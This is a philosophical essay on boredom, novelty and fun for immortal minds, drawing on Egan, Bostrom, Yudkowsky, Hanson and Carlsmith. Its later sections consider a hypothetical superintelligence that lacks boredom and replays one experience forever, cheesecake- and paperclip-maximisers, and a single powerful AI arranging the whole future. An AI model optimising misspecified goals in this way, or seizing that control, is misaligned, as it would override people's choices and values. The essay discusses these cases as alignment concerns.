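Commenters on *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a LessWrong post from 2011, objected that following a procedure is different from understanding it. One of them thought you could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper, but that this would not narrow the gap between the species. Another commenter defended Egan, pointing out that a person who can get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length while holding only a few equations in mind.

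One commenter also objected that filling enough notebooks might take 10^100 times the lifetime of the universe. That is a fair objection for mortals but a weaker one for immortals. The difficulty about understanding remains, and it matters more here because the immortal is supposed to enjoy the insight. Carol has all the patience and paper Egan asks for, but she is bored by carrying out a superintelligence's fun by hand, one step at a time.

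Egan's view doesn't imply that novelty runs out. A person whose notebook keeps growing is no longer a system of fixed size, and would still have everything understandable to work through. But if Egan is right, becoming smarter gets you to the same insights sooner without making new kinds of insight possible, and Yudkowsky loses his main reason for thinking that fun space expands as minds improve.

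### Bostrom's xylophone and his cup of tea

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a world where superintelligent machines do everything better than people can and human nature is completely malleable. Such a world could make anyone feel interested, but he distinguishes that feeling from "interestingness", the value a life has from actually being interesting. He expects interestingness to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, stay very high for a decade or so, and then fall below its level in even the stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made.

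Bostrom sees the same decline within a single life. He tells his imaginary students that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. They now operate at a much higher level, but their progress is slower in percentage terms. A mind that wanted to keep progressing at a toddler's rate would have to grow by a large percentage every year, and would soon reach the limits described in *Continuous Improvement*.

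Bostrom doesn't find the prospect bleak. A life that had stopped developing could resemble a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules, so that it is the same at one level and endlessly new at others. Some things also keep their value without being new. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as the one you had a century earlier. The number almost certainly alludes to Peer's 162,329 table legs, but it amounts to a little over two cups of tea a day, which few people would call a horrifying life.

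*Book Review*, an essay about *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If they did, he suggests, they could adjust their standards of interest a little and learn to appreciate finer differences. Yudkowsky had ruled out something close to this in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he says that a video-game level is still the same level if its pixels are a slightly different colour each time. In his view, a kaleidoscope would be worth watching only while the viewer could still learn something from its patterns.

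Yudkowsky's best reply to the forecast of decline is that nobody can know the list of deep insights is nearly complete. His Busy Beaver argument supports an endless supply of new principles but does not address their importance, so both men could be right. Discoveries might never stop but matter less and less. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that people with very long lives might not want all the answers at once. Ignorance could become scarce, he says, and people might set some mysteries aside like bottles of a rare champagne.

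It is harder to say whether tea and kaleidoscopes make up for the missing discoveries. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, raises a related problem about purpose. He complains that Bostrom suggests wonderful experiences might compensate for a lack of meaning but never explains how to weigh one against the other. Judging whether such experiences compensate for a lack of interestingness requires the same kind of weighing.

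### Doing without novelty

Robin Hanson, in a comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or just his own. Plenty of people, he wrote, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. If they want a new car every year, they want it for status rather than to learn from it. Another commenter replied that these lives vary more than they seem to, and that such people couldn't bear anything nearly as repetitive as a video game. Neither had any data, and the people Hanson described have had only a few decades to get bored.

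A third commenter brought up people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still love it. These players need far fewer resources than people who demand ever more complex games. If everybody got an equal share of resources, the *Mario Kart* players would live much longer, which also follows from Yudkowsky's arithmetic.

People who aren't naturally so contented could change their brains. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, would make boredom neurochemically impossible. A good argument for this is that boredom presumably evolved because it pushed our ancestors to explore, so once nothing useful remains to be found, a bored immortal suffers to no purpose.

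Yudkowsky accepts the evolutionary story but not the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that we now want novelty for its own sake, whatever its original function, just as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. Deleting boredom would therefore remove something immortals value along with the discomfort. But people who, on reflection, don't value novelty for its own sake would not have this reason to keep boredom, and Hanson's point was that there may be many such people.

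Yudkowsky is also willing to edit boredom in some cases. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees the same subroutines running over and over. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence would bore him in the same way. He answers that a mind that can edit itself may reasonably exempt its basic workings from boredom, just as we don't get bored with breathing.

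*Continuous Improvement* contains a more surprising exception. Yudkowsky worries that removing the hedonic treadmill comes "perilously close to tampering with Boredom itself". Yet at the end of the post he writes of the genetic set point, the level of happiness each person supposedly drifts back to whatever happens, "Delete it without a qualm." One commenter thought he had confused boredom, which is getting tired of reading the same book every day, with habituation, which is no longer being thrilled to get a new book every day. If that is right, you could delete habituation and still look for new books.

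Forgetting would restore novelty without removing the capacity for boredom. In Neil Gaiman's "The Goldfish Pool and Other Stories", a man explains that ornamental carp remember only the last thirty seconds, so each trip round their pool is a surprise. Immortals with ordinary brains would have to forget too, though more slowly, because a finite brain can't hold infinitely many memories. They could keep their personality and a few central memories and still find chess new every thousand years.

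Gorman doubts that forgetting would work so neatly. Memory is selective, and we may be least likely to forget the things that interested us most. Gorman also imagines a therapist who can help you enjoy life only by erasing your memory of having enjoyed it before. If that sounds futile, relearning chess for the tenth time may feel futile too. A stronger pill could make you forget that you had ever erased anything, but it might disrupt the continuity of your mind so badly that the person playing chess would no longer be you.

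### Where the views part

Part of this disagreement is about whether minds can keep growing. If they can't, Yudkowsky has to give up the claim that fun could last forever, and the remaining question is whether a mind would run out of new things before it ran out of resources. Resources could run out first for someone who needs 2 per cent more every year, and people who are content with tea may never notice that they have run out of new things.

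The views also differ on whether a changed mind is still you. Anyone who shares Williams's strict view of identity will see upgrading, forgetting and rewriting your tastes as being replaced, so Yudkowsky's remedy faces the same objection as Peer's. If you are satisfied with a chain of selves, each wanting one more day, you can use any of the three, and you need some other reason to prefer upgrading.

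Yudkowsky's reason is that novelty matters beyond how it feels. *God Mode is Boring*, a forum post about interestingness, offers a test case called the Pod, in which a hundred thousand monks sit in the highest state of meditative bliss and nothing ever happens. Readers who think the monks are missing something agree with Yudkowsky, and with Bostrom when he treats interestingness as a value of its own, while Pearce's proposal should appeal to those who think the monks have everything. Measuring the monks' happiness wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree that the monks are happy.

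## What this implies for specifying a good future

People who disagree about the blissful monks can each live as they prefer, unless one very powerful AI decides the whole future for everybody according to its own values. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities. He thinks that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. So an AI with that much power would have to care about novelty, and somebody would have to work out what caring about novelty means.

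### Which repetitions should bore a mind

Everything a mind does is repetitive if you look as closely as Carol has to. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky proposed switching off boredom at that level. Your visual cortex doesn't get bored with processing signals from your eyes, and nobody thinks it should. He also expected minds to rarely examine their own lowest level, since being aware of every computation takes a huge number of further computations.

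Seven years later, Yudkowsky found the same problem at the highest level of thinking. The chess program that can read its own code gets bored with its way of thinking, which is the same in every game. Yudkowsky imagines a person who is discovering the laws of physics but gets bored with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe anything they read on the message board 4chan instead. That would give them novelty, but they would stop making discoveries.

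Yudkowsky therefore wants a mind to tolerate repetition in its most basic and most general activities, and to look for novelty in between. Breathing shouldn't bore you, because it offers so few possibilities that you can't avoid repeating it, and because you need it to do anything else. Learning from evidence shouldn't bore you either, because it is part of who you are and leaves room for an immense variety of particular thoughts. The recoloured video-game level falls in between, and it should bore you because you learn nothing from the new colours. Yudkowsky is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and he doubts that human boredom works this way now.

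The hard part is deciding when two activities count as the same. Yudkowsky imagines alien civilizations whose boredom differs from ours. If their idea of sameness is narrower, a pixel in a new shade would be enough to keep them interested, and to us they would seem to do one thing forever. If it is broader, they might watch one human for one day and feel they had seen us all. Their civilization would look chaotic to us, since nobody would stick with a game long enough to get good at it. A programmer who wanted to give an AI human boredom would have to aim between these. Asking whether an activity can still teach you something is only a start, because somebody has to decide what counts as already learned.

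Several commenters thought he had made this too complicated, and argued that we don't get bored with things that serve a goal. Nobody tires of pressing the jump button in *Super Mario*, because jumping gets you to the next platform, and the same goes for breathing and thinking. This rule is simpler and may be closer to how people feel, but it exempts too many activities from boredom. Peer's latest table leg serves a goal because it brings him nearer to two hundred thousand, and so does every paperclip for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Another commenter pointed out that interest recovers with time. Strawberries every six months may never match the first ones, but it isn't obvious that they keep getting worse. A definition of boredom would have to account for the time between repetitions as well as how similar they are.

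The LessWrong writer jdp raises a more technical difficulty in *Varieties of Doom* (2025). The standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, assigns a number to each outcome. It can represent a preference for summer over winter, but jdp complains that it can't represent someone who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. That is true if an outcome is a single moment. If an outcome is a whole history, the theory can give repetitive histories lower numbers, but then someone has to specify which histories are repetitive.

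### The mind that lacks only boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human morality, including the standards by which we revise our morals, but without boredom, the desire to avoid doing the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. There may be nothing wrong with the experience itself, and you might be very glad to have it once.

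Yudkowsky describes two similar disasters. In one, a mind wants the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends but does neither. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that human value is fragile, meaning that losing any one of several parts of it would make the future worthless even if all the others survived. He doesn't claim this about every part.

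Spelled out, the argument about boredom needs five assumptions, most of which he defends in other posts:

1. A mind can have the rest of human values without boredom.
2. Greater intelligence improves a mind's methods but doesn't correct its ultimate goals. The mind won't look at its endless replay and notice a mistake, because by its own standards there isn't one.
3. For humans, novelty is a terminal value, something we want for its own sake, whatever boredom originally evolved for.
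4. A mind without this terminal value explores only while exploring pays.
5. The mind is powerful enough to arrange the whole future, and nobody can stop it.

Boredom probably can't be removed without changing the rest of the mind. Yudkowsky wrote in *In Praise of Boredom* that nobody knows how human nature would change if we eliminated a single emotion. A mind that had lost boredom but still valued learning for its own sake would also have a reason to stop the replay, because the second time through would teach it nothing. It would continue endlessly only if it also lost its love of learning or was made to forget.

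In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky told a different version of the story, in which the AI builds civilizations full of minds that experience the most exciting thing ever, over and over. If each mind experienced it only once, they would all be learning something new and would have no reason to be bored. But their lives would still lack variety from one to the next, so if you think that universe has gone wrong, you want more from a good future than minds that can get bored.

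### Does every capable mind get bored?

Yudkowsky's claim that such a mind explores only while exploring is worthwhile comes from a standard problem in AI research. You face a row of levers that pay out different amounts, and you don't have time to pull them all. Trying a new lever is exploration, and going back to the best one you know is exploitation.

Suppose the row is endless, each lever always pays the same amount, and the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If your best lever so far pays b, you give up b − ½ on average this turn by trying a new one. In return, your best payout rises by an average of (1 − b)²/2 for each of the n turns that remain. Exploring is worthwhile only while n(1 − b)²/2 is greater than b − ½. With a million turns left, you stop at the first lever that pays more than about 0.999, which takes roughly a thousand tries, and pull it for the remaining 999,000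 or so turns. With a hundred million turns, you would try about ten thousand levers, but exploring would take up only a tenth as large a share of your turns.

The supply of new levers never runs out in this example. However large fun space is, a mind that doesn't want novelty for its own sake could leave nearly all of it unexplored.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more vivid version in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, a superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake has a billion galaxies. It uses up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once any further improvement would be negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. They don't expect a real AI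 to be so simple, but the cheesecake eater acts sensibly given what it wants.

Tim Tyler, a frequent LessWrong commenter, objected that boredom is a universal instrumental value, useful for almost any goal. He argued that anything that has to do science or build spaceships will fail if it gets stuck doing the same thing, so a wide range of agents will acquire boredom without anyone building it in. He thought Yudkowsky's paperclip maker seemed immune to boredom only because it had exhausted the places worth searching. Another commenter wrote that fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, which mix many short moves with occasional long ones, because this pattern is mathematically optimal. On this view, human boredom approximates the best way to explore, and a superintelligence would have a better approximation.

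They are right that an agent that never explored would not get far. But an agent that explores only to find something has no reason to continue once it has found it. Tyler's own example has this weakness, since he wrote that a gold-mining agent would get bored with unprofitable research but never with digging holes. Such an agent could fill the universe with holes, which is much the kind of future Yudkowsky was worried about.

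Tyler argued more convincingly that exploration might last a very long time. Working out how to expand through a galaxy requires huge experiments, and an agent with a simple goal may develop space travel and nanotechnology along the way. In the lever example, exploration stops early because payouts can't exceed 1. If payouts had no ceiling and enormous ones turned up often enough, you could sensibly spend most of your life trying new levers. The commenter who mentioned Lévy flights suggested that a paperclip maker might need to solve undecidable problems, in which case it would never run out of interesting mathematics.

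Someone replied that variety tends to shrink as players approach perfection, since perfect players need far fewer strategies than middling players use. The video game *Elden Ring* was meant to challenge even experts for hours, but by 2022 people could finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through doors and twitching in place. Even if undecidable problems exist, a paperclip maker may never need to solve one.

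Tyler has a good case that capable AIs will act as if they were bored for as long as there is something useful to find. He gives no reason to expect them to seek novelty during the period after that, which could be nearly all of time. But Yudkowsky hasn't shown that useful discoveries would run out early.

An AI would also have little reason to give itself a taste for novelty later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering you a pill that makes you care about tiny titanium cubes above all else. You would be glad afterward that you took it, but that is no reason to take it now. Even an AI that started out with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. They add in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* that an AI that makes cubes was never trying to answer the question of how to have fun, so it hasn't answered it wrongly.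 They allow that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

In *Varieties of Doom*, jdp is more hopeful about this. Programs that write by predicting the next word tend to get stuck in loops, because each repetition makes another more likely, so a working AI agent will almost certainly need some way to break them. In jdp's view, human boredom may be a similar mechanism working over several timescales, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. Since we wouldn't value every version of boredom, jdp puts the odds that AI successors would get bored at 90 per cent, with a question mark. To estimate the chance of successors we would recognise as valuable, jdp multiplies this by five similar guesses, including ones about consciousness and avoiding wireheading, and gets 46 per cent. Then jdp lowers the estimate to one third to allow for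 factors left off the list, and advises readers to take the numbers "seriously but not literally".

The 90 per cent figure seems too high for the kind of boredom Yudkowsky cares about. An agent that never repeats a sentence could still eat the same cheesecake forever. An agent must break short loops to get anything done, but if its goal is repetitive, it has no practical need to break long ones.

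### How exact do the values have to be?

Readers often generalise from the boredom example to the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen for it is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law (the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it). Suppose two ways of scoring the future agree closely on all the familiar options. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, and the one that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure may lie where the two no longer agree. Its top score is then no evidence of its score on the right measure, so its expected value is about that of a random arrangement of matter, which is very little.

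Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also repeats the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of slight difference. Deleting boredom is very different from getting it slightly wrong. A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that a theory of fun should have error bars, because a creature that gets bored a little less easily than the median human might still be well worth having around.

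The argument also raises a problem about differences between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeats the best experiences forever, and Hanson's comment about people who like to keep winning in the same way suggests that others would be too. If they still felt this way after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as he regards a paperclip maker. If tiny differences are enough, the same might be true of most people relative to each other, or of you relative to yourself after reading a good book. Carlsmith finds this conclusion unappealing and thinks many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maker would. The conclusion wouldn't follow if everyone's values converged on reflection, but he notes that nobody has defended that claim. If people can tolerate real differences in each other's values, they can presumably tolerate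 some in an AI's, and we need to know how large those can be.

### From changing minds to changing the world

An AI with the right values would still have to decide what kind of life to make possible, and Yudkowsky's advice on this changed a good deal after 2002. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he readily proposed rewiring people's emotions. His example of altruism in a safe world was helping a loved one conquer a kingdom in the online game *EverQuest*.

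He thought the help would count as real altruism only if the loved one wanted the kingdom enough to be unhappy without it. So either people keep a limited amount of unhappiness, or they adjust their emotions until giving someone a great benefit feels as satisfying as preventing a disaster. He thought a more intricate arrangement would be better, in which the loved one's exoself would let her be unhappy about the missing kingdom only if it predicted that she would eventually conquer one, perhaps a very long time later.

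He called this "managed unhappiness" and wasn't sure the future should include it. If you could switch your unhappiness off, it might not seem real, and the person helping you might feel they were solving an artificial problem. His remedy was more rewiring, which could remove the part of your mind that makes suffering seem real only when it is unavoidable, or the part that tempts you to switch it off.

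Yudkowsky had reservations about some simulated experiences. You could play Scully in a simulated episode of *The X-Files* and save Mulder, a puppet controlled by an AI. But if you first erase your memory that it is a simulation, it is unclear whether anyone has consented to Scully's unpleasant moments. If you keep the memory but change your emotions so that you are just as desperate to save the puppet, he thought you might have crossed into self-delusion.

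By *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky had become much more cautious. He thought tampering with minds was more fraught, ethically and practically, than tampering with bodies and environments. He advised trying changes to the environment first, and then preferring small changes to a mind over big ones. He no longer proposed managing anyone's unhappiness for the sake of altruism. He wrote that a good future will run low on victims to rescue, but that people can still care about friends and family, truth, freedom and common projects.

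He also wanted people to steer their own lives. A world with stable rules that are the same for everyone is one simple way to allow this. Its designers choose good rules at the start and don't adjust individual lives afterwards. An exoself that decides when you may be sad fits badly into such a world. He would also keep vastly superior minds from taking part in human affairs, because most people don't like being overshadowed. He thought that AIs could probably be powerful without being conscious or interfering in people's lives.

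Another law rules out a life of one great video game after another, even if the games are complex and never run out of novelty, because disconnected episodes with no lasting consequences don't make a life story. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal of ever more complicated social games would therefore pass only if something carried over from one game to the next.

Each of these laws rules out some futures that might otherwise look attractive, but together they don't identify the best of the remaining futures or determine which law should give way when two conflict. For instance, Yudkowsky wants people to get smarter at a rate that lets them make sense of their old experiences, but this requires altering their minds. He doesn't want gods choreographing people's lives, but he also wants difficult locks on dangerous options, and somebody has to design the locks. He left meeting all these requirements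 at once "as an exercise to the reader", and admitted that the list was incomplete because he hadn't got round to humour.

One commenter suggested that it would be quicker to list what you want to keep out of a good world. Another replied that you could write an algorithm to label any proposed thing "include" or "exclude". That algorithm would need a definition of sameness to apply the law about novelty, and nobody has yet supplied one. Without it, a powerful AI could satisfy the law by changing the colour of the pixels.
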